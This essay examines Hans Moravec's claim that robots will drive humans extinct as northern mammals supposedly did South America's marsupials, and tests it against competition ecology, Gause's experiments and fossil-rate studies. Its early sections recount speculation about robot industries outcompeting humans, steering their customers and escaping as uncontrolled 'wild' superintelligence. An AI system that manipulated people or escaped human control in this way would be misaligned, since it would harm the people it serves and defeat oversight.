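# What the fossil record of faunal replacement says about humans being outcompeted by AI

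## The claim that AI will replace humans as placentals replaced marsupials

Faunal replacement is a change in which one group of animals takes the place of another. The fossil record contains many examples, including one from the Americas. Until a few million years ago, sea separated North and South America, and each continent had its own mammals. Then a land bridge, the Isthmus of Panama, rose between them. Animals crossed in both directions, and many of South America's native mammals are now extinct. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) that superior robots would do to humans what the northern mammals had done to the southern ones.

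The passage became widely known in April 2000, when Wired printed Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted Moravec at length. Moravec starts from a general rule: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Ten million years ago, he writes, South America resembled present-day Australia. Its mammals were marsupials, the mostly pouched group that includes kangaroos, and some were counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Once the isthmus had risen, northern mammals needed "only a few thousand years" to eliminate almost all of them. The northerners were placentals, the group that includes cats, horses and humans, and Moravec credits them with "slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems". He concludes that robots in a completely free market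 would affect humans in the same way.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A biological species almost never survives an encounter with a superior competitor.
2. South America is an example: placentals with a slight advantage eliminated almost all the marsupials there. (Moravec adds in passing that humans have done the same to countless species.)
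3. Robots would be superior to humans.
4. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would drive the price of all three beyond human reach.
5. Humans who cannot afford the necessities of life cannot go on living. In such a market, therefore, robots would squeeze humans out of existence.

Moravec uses South America to support a strong version of his opening rule. In his account, the northern mammals were only slightly superior, yet they quickly replaced almost all the southern ones. If a small advantage did that, a large one should do even more damage, and Moravec expected robots to have a large one. He told an interviewer in the 1990s that by around 2040 there would be no job that people did better than robots. If the southern mammals died out for another reason, this inference from small to large loses its support. The fourth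 premise would be unaffected, because it is about markets and doesn't depend on fossils.

If "superior" only means "the one that survives", the opening rule is true by definition and predicts nothing. The rule has content only if someone can measure superiority before the outcome is known. Moravec offers such measures when he mentions metabolism, reproduction and nervous systems. The word also implies no praise. Joy quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that self-copying machines might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" and still have no more value than crabgrass.

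In the passage, the robot industries compete among themselves and harm humans incidentally, without attacking anyone, much as tenants suffer when richer bidders move into a town. This is close to what biologists call competitive exclusion, the loss of one species because another takes the resources it needs.

Moravec had earlier made the economic argument without mentioning marsupials, in *The Age of Robots* (1993). The section has the same heading as the later passage, "The Short Run", but it opens with the Industrial Revolution and the home workers whom factories put out of business. Moravec argued there that people in service jobs depend on customers who work in farming and manufacturing. As robots take over those industries, service workers lose their customers, because robots buy no services. Money accumulates in the industries and stops circulating. Prices of basic goods then fall,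 yet people still cannot buy them, and in the extreme case robots fill warehouses with essentials that nobody can pay for. Humans go without in this version because they lose their incomes. In the later passage they go without because prices rise out of reach, and only that version resembles two animals that need the same scarce food.

The 1993 essay also brings out the role of ownership, which the later passage omits. Employers can replace workers, but under existing law owners keep their property until they sell it. A rise in the price of land and energy therefore enriches people who already own them, even as it ruins those who must buy them. Getting from the fourth premise to the extinction of everyone requires the further premise that humans own too little or will not keep what they own.

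### Moravec's qualification, and what Joy made of it

The conclusion holds only for a completely free market, and Moravec immediately adds that nobody lives in one. "There is probably some breathing room," he writes, because governments coerce behaviour that markets would not produce, especially by collecting taxes. He thinks wise use of that power could let people live "in high style" on what the robots produce, perhaps for a long time.

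In Moravec's 1993 essay, governments would tax robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. (Moravec also mentions a proposal by James Albus, a government automation researcher, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.) Robots would have no vote, and Moravec calls the vote one of the very few advantages humans would retain. Voters' main job would be to protect their benefits. To keep the companies obedient, humans would build the law into the machines' motives, including clauses that oblige law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws. But he thought communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, and companies that studied their customers closely enough would learn to steer them, like adults redirecting toddlers.

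In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile of Moravec, Platt asked him whether robot companies would cheat on their taxes under this arrangement. Moravec pointed to police provisions and antitrust rules. When Platt objected that the system still looked unstable, Moravec agreed: "It is unstable." He described one way it could fail. A company with a research division in space goes bankrupt, nobody supervises what it leaves behind, and the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that evolves outside human control.

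Moravec has since given a reason to think the protection is weaker than he once supposed. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave at 77, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted, but that he misjudged one important thing. He had expected people to program advanced AI in modules, function by function, whereas neural networks learn their abilities from data. Because people do not write those abilities line by line, he now thinks humans are even less able to constrain AI, and he expects them to make way for it in the end. If he is right, his own 1993 scheme has the same problem, because it relied on laws that engineers could install in the machines.

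Joy reproduced the paragraph about breathing room, but he summarized Moravec as saying that "humans clearly face extinction". That fairly describes the end Moravec expected but leaves out the long interval before it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of *Robot* on his website, Moravec does write that robots could "rather quickly" displace humans from existence. But he also thinks people can probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, in the care of "tame" superintelligences, though the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

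Moravec and Joy differed most over whether humans should mind being replaced. Moravec had long regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes him looking forward in 1987 to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". This view fits poorly with the South American comparison, since placentals did not descend from marsupials. Joy doubted that the robots would be our children in any sense. Whether they would be has no bearing on whether biological humans would survive.

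Joy was alarmed less by prices than by technologies that copy themselves and knowledge that would let small groups cause mass destruction, and he proposed giving up certain lines of research altogether. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay just before it went on sale, presented it as a break with the high-technology industry's usual optimism. Joy was more hopeful than Moravec about the economics Moravec described. When *Salon* asked him about Moravec's views that spring, he answered that people had designed their constitution and their economy, and could choose to have a social safety net. T0Morrow (2000), in *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, a post to an internet mailing list, quoted the reply and objected that Joy misunderstood how spontaneous orders work. Joy and T0Morrow disagree about Moravec's qualification, in particular whether a society can decide to keep its members out of a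 competition they would lose.

### Three things "outcompeted" can mean

The claim that AI will outcompete humans can mean that humans will go extinct, that their population will become much smaller, or that they will lose control over resources. Moravec's passage predicts the extinction of biological humans. The other two predictions are easy to confuse with this one. Joy's essay includes descriptions of both, taken from a text by Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber, which Joy found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

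Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people and that a small elite controls them, so the elite no longer needs human labour. A ruthless elite may kill the majority, and a humane one may lower the birth rate until the majority has died out. In either case the human population shrinks enormously, but the species survives and some humans remain in control.

He also considers the case in which no elite keeps control. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to manage and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Billions of people might live well in such a world, but they would have no say in how it uses its land, energy and materials. According to The Futurist (1999), Moravec muses about a similar possibility in *Robot*, that humans may end up like animals in a nature preserve,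 or as pets.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. Grey wolves, for example, have lost much of their range to people but are in no danger of extinction. Fossils can show that a species disappeared and, with enough specimens, that it became rarer or retreated to a smaller area. Control over resources leaves hardly any trace in fossils, and among animals it is not clear what it would mean beyond access to food and territory.

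### Terms and dates

Marsupials give birth after a short pregnancy to tiny, undeveloped young, which finish growing attached to a teat, often inside a pouch. Placentals carry their young for much longer and feed them through the placenta. The two lineages split well over 100 million years ago. Palaeontologists use the broader term "metatherian" for marsupials and the extinct mammals more closely related to them than to placentals. They need this term for South American fossils such as the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, which was a metatherian but not, strictly, a marsupial.

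A species is, roughly, a set of animals that breed with one another and not with outsiders. A genus is a group of closely related species. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) and Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) are usually classified as two species of the genus *Homo*. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and can be any size. The placentals are a clade with several thousand living species.

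Moravec states his rule for species but illustrates it with clades. A clade of a hundred species can lose ninety of them and later recover. Humans are a single species and can't recover that way, which makes their position look worse than that of the marsupials. But particular species can also do well while their clade dwindles, so what happens to a clade doesn't reliably predict what happens to any one species in it.

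The incumbent is the species or clade that already holds a place when a newcomer arrives. In Moravec's comparison, humans are now the incumbents, as the southern marsupials once were.

Geologists write "Ma" for "million years ago". These are the intervals that matter here, with rounded dates:

| Interval | Dates | Some events |
|---|---|---|
| Palaeozoic era | 539–252 Ma | Shellfish called brachiopods abound on the sea floor; the era ends in the largest known mass extinction |
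| Mesozoic era | 252–66 Ma | Dinosaurs; marsupial and placental lineages separate |
| Palaeocene, Eocene and Oligocene epochs | 66–23 Ma | Mammals diversify after the dinosaurs |
| Miocene epoch | 23–5.3 Ma | Includes Moravec's starting point, 10 Ma |
| Pliocene epoch | 5.3–2.6 Ma | The Isthmus of Panama closes, at about 3 Ma on the usual dating |
| Pleistocene epoch | 2.6 Ma to 11,700 years ago | Ice ages; Neanderthals disappear about 40,000 years ago |
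| Holocene epoch | 11,700 years ago to now | Farming, cities, machines |

### A replacement and its cause

Suppose a lower layer of rock holds the bones of one kind of predator and a higher layer holds another kind. We can see that the second replaced the first, but not why. The newcomers may have caught the prey that the incumbents needed, killed the incumbents outright, or brought a disease. A change of climate could have killed off the incumbents and suited the newcomers. Or the incumbents may have died out long before the newcomers arrived.

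A replacement is an active displacement if the newcomer causes the incumbent's decline, and passive if the newcomer takes a place that some other cause has emptied. Moravec's argument needs active displacement, specifically by competition. Replacement by predation would be a precedent for a different danger. His remedy, a pension, would be useless against it, because a pension helps people who face high prices but doesn't protect them from being hunted.

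So we need to ask the same factual questions about South America and any case we compare with it. Were the incumbents already declining when the newcomers arrived? Did the two need the same limiting resources in the same places and at the same times, which ecologists call niche overlap? Did the newcomers take those resources, kill the incumbents, or benefit from a change in the environment? How many incumbents survived, and under what conditions? Australia's marsupials, rival shellfish, ancient dogs, the large animals that humans met as they spread, and the Neanderthals can all provide evidence. Steam locomotives and working horses can too, if we adapt the questions, since their fate depended on owners and prices, as in Moravec's market.

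## When competition eliminates a species, and how fossils can show it

A laboratory is the easiest place to watch competition eliminate a species, because the experimenter can rule out predators, disease and bad weather. In the early 1930s Georgy Gause, a biologist in Moscow, ran such an experiment with *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. He reported the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934).

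Gause kept two species of *Paramecium*, *P. aurelia* and the larger *P. caudatum*, in glass tubes of salt solution. He fed them a bacterium that could not multiply in the solution. Each day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge to make the *Paramecium* sink, drew off the old liquid and added fresh liquid with a measured dose of bacteria. This kept the food supply limited, constant and all of one kind. He also removed a tenth of each population every day for counting and discarded it afterward.

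Each species multiplied quickly and then levelled off when grown alone in a tube. On the smallest ration, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. (Gause compared volumes because one *P. aurelia* is about two-fifths the size of one *P. caudatum*.) When he put them in the same tube, both grew for about five days, until they were eating all the food. *P. aurelia* then kept increasing, while *P. caudatum* declined until none were left.

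Gause attributed this mainly to *P. aurelia*'s faster reproduction. Whenever he removed a tenth of the population, some food was left over, and *P. aurelia* took more than its share. But the bacterium in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. In experiments without that bacterium, which Gause ran with two colleagues, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* withstood waste products better. Which species would win depended on which of those abilities mattered more. A change in conditions can therefore reverse which species is the better competitor.

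*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, gives diet as the likely reason. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

### The competition equations

Gause was testing equations that the mathematician Vito Volterra and, independently, Alfred Lotka had worked out. They start from the growth of one population living alone:

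dN/dt = rN × (K − N) / K

N is the number of animals, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The growth rate r is how fast each animal would add to the population with unlimited room. K is the carrying capacity, the number at which growth stops. Gause thought of the fraction (K − N)/K as the share of places still vacant. It is close to 1 when the tube is nearly empty and falls to 0 when the tube is full.

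A competitor fills some of those places. If species 1 is the incumbent and species 2 the newcomer, the equations become:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) / K₂

The new symbols, a₁₂ and a₂₁, are the competition coefficients. The first, a₁₂, is how much one more newcomer slows the incumbents' growth, relative to one more incumbent. The second, a₂₁, is how much one more incumbent slows the newcomers' growth, relative to one more newcomer. If a₁₂ is 0, newcomers don't affect the incumbents' growth. If it is 0.5, two newcomers slow that growth as much as one extra incumbent would. If it is 1, each newcomer slows it as much as an extra incumbent would.

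Coefficients can also exceed 1. Gause calculated that in one oat broth, a single *Stylonychia* (another single-celled organism) took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Stylonychia* had almost no effect on *Paramecium*. So a coefficient measured in one environment may be badly wrong in another.

To find out who wins, suppose first that the incumbents have the place to themselves, so that N₁ equals K₁, and that a handful of newcomers arrive. N₂ is then almost zero, and the bracket in the newcomers' equation comes to K₂ − a₂₁K₁. The newcomers spread if this is positive, that is, if

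K₂ > a₂₁K₁

Now suppose that the newcomers have filled the place, so that N₂ equals K₂, and only a few incumbents remain. The bracket in the incumbents' equation comes to K₁ − a₁₂K₂. The incumbents recover, and so persist, if

K₁ > a₁₂K₂

Competitive exclusion of the incumbent happens when the newcomer can spread and the incumbent cannot recover. If each can increase when rare, they coexist. Here are some examples, all with an incumbent whose carrying capacity is 100:

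| Both coefficients | K₂ | Does the newcomer spread? | Does the incumbent persist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Yes (110 > 100) | No (100 < 110) | The incumbent disappears |
| 0.7 | 110 | Yes (110 > 70) | Yes (100 > 77) | They coexist, at about 45 incumbents and 78 newcomers |
| 0.7 | 150 | Yes (150 > 70) | No (100 < 105) | The incumbent disappears |
| 1.2 | 110 | No (110 < 120) | No (100 < 132) | Whichever is already common keeps the other out |

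Setting both brackets to zero gives N₁ + 0.7N₂ = 100 and 0.7N₁ + N₂ = 110. Solving these equations gives N₁ ≈ 45 and N₂ ≈ 78.

Moravec's inference from a slight superiority to almost total elimination works in the top row, where the two species need exactly the same things. Any advantage is enough there, and its size affects only how long the replacement takes. When the coefficients are 0.7, the same 10 per cent advantage reduces the incumbent's numbers by more than half but doesn't eliminate it. The newcomer would need a carrying capacity above about 143 (100 divided by 0.7) to do that. Partial overlap therefore protects an incumbent only against a slightly better rival. In the bottom row, where each species harms the other more than it harms itself, being there first is enough to hold off a slightly better rival.

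Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, express this trade-off using niche overlap, ρ, which is 1 when overlap is complete. They show that two species coexist if the ratio of their competitive abilities lies between ρ and 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 1.43, hence the figure of 143. At complete overlap both limits are 1, which leaves no room for coexistence.

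The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither condition, which seems odd given how Gause explained his result. His figures show why they mattered. He estimated from food consumption that one unit of *P. caudatum* took the place of 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. Since 1.64 × 64 is 105, the equations give an exact tie. Gause broke the tie by removing a tenth of each population every day, which lowers the level a population can sustain by about 0.1/r, or 9 per cent for *P. aurelia* and 13 per cent for the slower-growing *P. caudatum*. Predators or hard winters could tip a contest between two animals in the same way. It would then be artificial to say that competition or the environment alone removed the loser.

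### What the equations leave out

The equations assume that the carrying capacities and coefficients are fixed and that no animals migrate in or out. NIMBioS's *Interspecific Competition*, a teaching module on the model, lists environmental change, disease and chance among the things that can alter the outcome.

Predation needs different equations from competition. When Gause put the predator *Didinium* in with *P. caudatum*, it ate every one and then starved. Unlike a winning competitor, which is left with the food, a predator may destroy its own food supply by winning. Predation can also look like competition. Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, point out that two species with a shared predator can reduce each other's numbers without interacting directly, which ecologists call apparent competition. For example, if rabbits become common, they may support more foxes, which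 then eat more hares.

Exclusion also depends on space. Organisms mix freely in a test tube, but real landscapes have refuges. Mühlbauer and colleagues refitted Gause's *Paramecium* data with modern software and found that the competition equations matched them closely. The corresponding predator–prey equations did not fit a 1963 experiment in which a predatory mite hunted a plant-eating one across a grid of oranges, and both populations kept rising and falling unevenly for 60 weeks. Patchiness can also help weaker competitors survive. According to the review *Synthetic Ecosystems* (2024), competitors that disperse only locally can sometimes avoid exclusion.

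Finally, the equations leave out evolution. Over thousands of generations, an incumbent may shift to other food or change in body size, which lowers the coefficients. This is called character displacement, and it can save a species that has another niche available and enough time to adapt to it.

### Did the two meet, and did they need the same things?

Nobody can measure K or a₁₂ for an extinct animal, so palaeontologists have to rely on the order and location of events and what they can infer from fossils about how the animals lived.

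If newcomers actively displaced the incumbents, the incumbents should have declined after the newcomers arrived, and declined most where the two lived side by side. If the replacement was passive, the incumbents should have dwindled before the newcomers arrived, or declined just as much in places the newcomers never reached. Those places are the nearest thing to an experimental control.

In a mixed case, competition makes a decline permanent without having caused it. A catastrophe may clear out the incumbents, after which the newcomers get in first and block their return, as in the bottom row of the table. *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* (2023) attributes a hypothesis of this kind about clams to an earlier palaeontologist, Steele-Petrović.

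Overlap in time is hard to check because few animals fossilize and people find only some of those that do. The oldest known fossil of a newcomer therefore usually dates from after it arrived, and the youngest known fossil of an incumbent usually dates from before it went extinct. As a result, two species that met can appear to be separated by a long gap. Dating adds further error. Dates that are uncertain by 200,000 years, for example, cannot show whether the incumbents vanished just before or just after the newcomers came, and Moravec allowed only a few thousand years for the whole South American replacement.

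To overlap in place, two species must share a habitat as well as a continent, since a forest hunter and a grassland hunter may rarely meet. Palaeontologists infer diet from body size, tooth shape, microscopic scratches on the teeth, and the chemistry of the enamel, which varies with what an animal ate. Animals with the same diet compete only if the food is scarce enough to limit them. Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, observe that studies seldom show conclusively that two fossil clades were ecologically equivalent. They chose to study bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, partly because one colony can grow over another and fossils sometimes preserve the overgrowth.

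### The double wedge

For a long time palaeontologists argued mostly from diversity curves. They plotted each clade through time as a band, with the width showing its number of species or genera. If one band tapers while the other broadens, they look like two wedges. This pattern can suggest, but does not prove, that one clade pushed the other out.

The double wedge is weak evidence, because a change in climate that harms one clade and suits the other would also produce it, as would two unrelated trends in opposite directions. The species behind the curves may have lived on different continents. The number of known species also depends partly on how much rock of each age survives and how thoroughly people have searched it. Strotz and Lieberman (2023), in *The end of the line*, accept that palaeontologists have usually cited a double wedge as evidence of displacement, but they consider it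 very hard to show that one curve caused the other.

### Birth–death models

Newer methods look at the rates behind the curves. In a birth–death model each species has some chance per million years of giving rise to a new one, the origination rate (λ), and some chance of dying out, the extinction rate (μ). To test for competition, researchers let the incumbents' rates depend on D₂, the number of species in the supposed rival clade. A simple version is:

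λ₁ = λ₀ × (1 − gD₂)

μ₁ = μ₀ × (1 + hD₂)

Here λ₀ and μ₀ are the incumbents' origination and extinction rates when no rivals exist, and g and h measure how much each rival species lowers origination and raises extinction. If h were 0.02, 50 rival species would double the incumbents' extinction rate. Researchers estimate g and h from the fossils and test whether they differ clearly from zero. The approach comes from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski adapted by counting kinds of animals instead of individual animals. Other researchers have since applied related models to fossil dogs and their rivals.

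A clade can shrink because its species die out faster, or because fewer new species appear while extinction continues at its usual rate. Diversity curves do not distinguish between these, so separating extinction and origination rates is an improvement.

The rates also have to allow for missing fossils. Lidgard and colleagues borrowed a technique from ecologists, who mark animals, release them and count how many they catch again. A genus found in an older layer and a younger one must have existed in between, even if nobody has found it there. The frequency of such gaps shows the chance of finding a genus that was present. If that chance is 60 per cent, 30 known genera imply that about 50 existed.

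A clear positive h is better evidence than a double wedge, but it is still a statistical association. If cooling caused the rivals to multiply and also killed the incumbents, leaving temperature out of the model would make the rivals appear responsible. Researchers can correct for this by adding a variable such as temperature or sea level, but they have to think of the right one and have a good record of it.

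### Granger causality

Another method, from economics, tests whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. The first series "Granger-causes" the second, a term named after the economist Clive Granger, if adding its past values improves predictions already based on all other available information, including the second series' own past. The newcomers' origination rate would qualify if its rises regularly preceded rises in the incumbents' extinction rate.

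Lidgard and colleagues applied this to pairs of rates. Put in simpler symbols than theirs, the central equation is:

dX₂ = −s × [X₂ − m₂ − β(X₁ − m₁)] dt + random change

X₁ could be the newcomers' origination rate and X₂ the incumbents' extinction rate, with m₁ and m₂ as their long-run averages. After a disturbance, X₂ drifts back towards its usual level at a speed set by s. If β is not zero, that level shifts when X₁ changes. The team compared five possibilities for each pair: no link, X₁ affecting X₂, X₂ affecting X₁, each affecting the other, and correlation without either affecting the other.

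The word "causality" overstates what the method shows, because one thing can help predict another without causing it. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict a storm. Likewise, if a change in sea level affected newcomers quickly and incumbents slowly, the newcomers' rates would predict the incumbents' fate even if the two never competed. Granger's definition guards against this error only if the analysis includes the other relevant series, such as sea level.

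### Four criteria for blaming competition

Strotz and Lieberman set a much stricter standard. In their view nobody can confirm competition as the main cause of a particular extinction, taken in isolation, unless the case meets four criteria:

1. Researchers can measure the traits that mattered to the survival of individuals in the extinct group.
2. They have identified direct competitors that overlapped with the group in space, in time and in the resources they needed.
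3. They have a complete, well-dated record of the group from its beginning to its end, which includes the vast majority of its individuals, and they know at least when each competitor first appeared.
4. Causes other than competition are absent or irrelevant.

Strotz and Lieberman think fossil clades that meet all four requirements are very hard or impossible to find. The hardest requirement to meet is excluding other causes, because the environment has never stayed constant for long. They therefore turned to steam locomotives, which have good production records.

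The requirement about other causes is probably too strict as a definition of when competition matters. If a drought halves a species' food and a rival eats what is left, competition may have been decisive even though the drought also mattered. But the criteria are a good guide to what a confident claim would need, and the famous fossil replacements fall well short of them.

Strotz and Lieberman also suggest that competition may eliminate a whole clade only when niche overlap is nearly total and the incumbent cannot move into a new way of life. The equations give a reason to doubt the overlap condition, because a large enough advantage can make up for partial overlap. The steam locomotives can't be used to test that condition, because they overlapped almost completely with diesel and electric engines, competing for the same traffic on the same tracks.

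### Why a negative result may mean little

A study may find no sign of competition because its time intervals are too long to show it. Lidgard and colleagues divided about 150 million years into 33 intervals, averaging more than four million years each. If newcomers eliminated a competitor within 10,000 years, their arrival and its disappearance would usually fall in the same interval, and no statistical method could recover the order.

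Competition can also do damage that doesn't show up in counts of species or genera. In the example with coefficients of 0.7, the incumbent lost 55 per cent of its population, yet the number of species rose from one to two. Lidgard and colleagues would have liked to use each group's abundance, but such data are scarce over long periods, and broken colonies make individual bryozoans especially hard to count. They acknowledge that they may have missed real links even with more than 40,000 fossil occurrences.

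Negative evidence is much stronger when well-dated fossils show that the incumbents died out a million years before the newcomers came, and people have searched the intervening rocks thoroughly. In that case, the newcomers did not cause the extinction. A statistical estimate that puts the effect of competition close to zero is also informative if its margin of error is narrow. If the margin is wide enough to include a strong effect, the question remains open.

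### From clades to a single species

Competition takes place between individual animals, but Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, warns that it is hard to infer an interaction's effect on a clade's diversity from its effect on organisms. Lidgard and colleagues found an example in their bryozoans, where changes in each group's share of the species at individual sites did not help predict how fast genera appeared or died out worldwide.

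The reverse inference is no safer. If a rival reduces a clade's origination rate without changing its extinction rate, the clade will dwindle and may vanish, though none of its species dies out sooner than it would have otherwise. The rival has displaced the clade through competition, but this is not evidence about the survival chances of a single species, such as *Homo sapiens*, for which only the effect on extinction matters.

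Even that effect is hard to translate into the risk to a single species, because the rates are averages over many species and long periods. An extinction rate of 0.2 per species per million years means a species lasts five million years on average. If a rival doubles that rate, the clade may eventually die out, but a given species' chance of extinction in the next thousand years rises only from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. A newcomer could also wipe out one species within a century with little visible change in the clade's long-term rates.

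## Why northern mammals came to dominate South America

Moravec was describing what biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, PNAS, 2020) reports that 45 per cent of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of those living north of Central America have southern ancestors. Moravec was right that northern mammals did better, but wrong about which animals lived in the south, how long the replacement took and how many of the natives survived.

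### Errors in Moravec's account

Moravec wrote that South America had marsupial counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. The nearest thing to a tiger was a sparassodont, a member of the metatherians, the group that includes marsupials. But the animals that lived like deer were native ungulates, which were hoofed placental plant-eaters. They included the heavily built *Toxodon* and the long-necked *Macrauchenia*. Charles Darwin was among the first to collect fossils of both, as *Ancient collagen reveals evolutionary history of the endemic South American 'ungulates'* recounts, and palaeontologists long argued about what they were related to. Ancient proteins and DNA have now placed *Macrauchenia* and its kin, the litopterns, with horses, tapirs and rhinoceroses, according to *Phylogenetic tree of Litopterna and Perissodactyla indicates a complex early history*.

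Sloths, anteaters and armadillos are placentals too. So are rodents and monkeys, whose ancestors probably drifted across the Atlantic from Africa some 40 million years ago. *South American Fossil Mammals*, an online guide, calls them "lucky arrivals". By 10 million years ago, placentals had lived in South America for tens of millions of years.

This undermines the mechanism Moravec proposed. He credited the northerners with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, but that compares placentals with marsupials and cannot explain why one set of placentals replaced another. Ground sloths fit his explanation especially poorly. *Metabolic skinflint or spendthrift?* predicts that they had low metabolic rates, and suggests that they therefore needed less food and perhaps competed less with other large plant-eaters. Yet sloths were among the most successful southern emigrants.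 Of the roughly 23 southern genera that Carrillo and colleagues count in North America during the early and middle Pleistocene, nine were sloths or their close relatives.

The dates are wrong as well. Prevosti, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *New radiometric 40Ar–39Ar dates and faunistic analyses refine evolutionary dynamics*, dated fossil-bearing layers in the Pampas, the plains of central Argentina. They measured argon in glassy fragments that meteorite impacts had probably melted. Combined with other dates from Argentina, their results give this sequence:

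| Event in Argentina | Date |
|---|---|
| Oldest known northern immigrant, a relative of raccoons | about 7.2 Ma |
| Oldest mice of the northern family Cricetidae | between 7.0 and 5.5 Ma |
| Oldest securely dated peccary, a pig-like animal | shortly before 3.74 Ma |
| Chapadmalal fauna, with the highest extinction rate in the series | about 3.74 to 3.04 Ma |
| Oldest known horses, dogs and weasel relatives | 2.9 to 2.6 Ma |

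The largest waves of migration came later still, in four pulses between about 2.8 million and 125,000 years ago. The last pulse came about seven million years after the first raccoon arrived, more than a thousand times as long as Moravec allowed.

Finally, many of the native mammals are still there. South America has about a hundred species of opossum, along with sloths, armadillos, monkeys, capybaras and guinea pigs. Some natives spread north, including the Virginia opossum, which now lives as far north as Canada. In Panama, 57 per cent of living mammals have southern origins, compared with 5 per cent of those in its early Miocene fossils. *A Pleistocene freshwater ichthyofaunal assemblage from central Argentina* describes a late Pleistocene Pampas where giant animals of southern descent lived alongside northern cats, dogs, bears and hoofed mammals. By then the northern mammals had been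 in the region for more than two million years. Most of the giants died out only after humans arrived.

The 45 per cent figure counts many genera as being of "northern origin" even though they evolved in South America from an immigrant ancestor. The largest group is the sigmodontine rodents, mostly small mice and rats, which have more than 500 species according to *Phylogenomics of sigmodontine rodents (Cricetidae)*. Their diversification after reaching South America accounts for much of the northern mammals' success.

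### The explanation by northern superiority

Moravec was exaggerating a view that leading palaeontologists had held for decades. George Gaylord Simpson, author of *Splendid Isolation* (1980), thought the northern mammals were better competitors because they had already survived competition with repeated waves of animals from Asia, while South America's mammals had been sheltered. In 1976 David Webb applied the idea to hoofed mammals, proposing that the northern ones had displaced the natives.

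Webb, Larry Marshall, Jack Sepkoski and David Raup then counted genera on both continents and published the results in 1982. They found that the number of genera emigrating from each continent was at first roughly proportional to the number living there. The imbalance developed afterward, when northern immigrants in South America gave rise to many new genera and southern immigrants in North America gave rise to few. For the next four decades, the standard explanation was that the northerners had diversified faster, which many people took as a sign of superiority.

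The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin* traces the older idea of superior northern mammals and inferior southern ones to colonial attitudes. Those attitudes may explain why the idea was appealing, but to judge whether it was false we need the rates at which animals crossed between the continents, diversified and died out.

### Four ways to get a lopsided exchange

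Carrillo and colleagues set out four mechanisms that could have filled South America with northern genera, alone or in combination:

1. Northern genera crossed at a higher rate.
2. Northern immigrants produced new genera faster once they had crossed.
3. Southern natives died out faster.
4. Both sides crossed at the same rate, but the north had more genera to send.

They tested these with 19,878 fossil occurrences of land mammals, 16,859 from North America and 3,019 from South America. An occurrence is a record of one kind of animal at one place and time. Their birth–death model estimated how often genera appeared and vanished, and a second model estimated how often they spread to the other continent. Both models allowed for missing fossils, which was important because a northern genus in the Pleistocene was 3.75 times as likely as a southern one to leave a record in any period. The team ran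 the analyses 100 times with different plausible dates for each fossil.

The first mechanism does not explain the northern dominance, because northern and southern genera spread at similar rates. In the Pleistocene, the average northern genus spread south 0.65 times per million years and the average southern genus spread north 0.60 times, and the plausible ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely. In the Pliocene, both rates were 0.03 per million years.

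The second also found no support, since immigrants did not diversify significantly faster in one continent than in the other. The third did find support. These are the rates for each continent's natives, per existing genus per million years:

| Period | North: new genera | North: extinctions | South: new genera | South: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6–5.3 Ma) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
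| Pliocene (5.3–2.6 Ma) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Early and middle Pleistocene (2.6–0.126 Ma) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The Pliocene extinction rates matter most. The southern rate was 0.32 (plausible range 0.24 to 0.40) and the northern rate was 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23), so the ranges do not overlap. At these rates, a southern genus alive at the start of the Pliocene had about a 42 per cent chance of surviving to the end, and a northern one about 62 per cent. Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, the estimated number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in the south and 25 per cent in the north.

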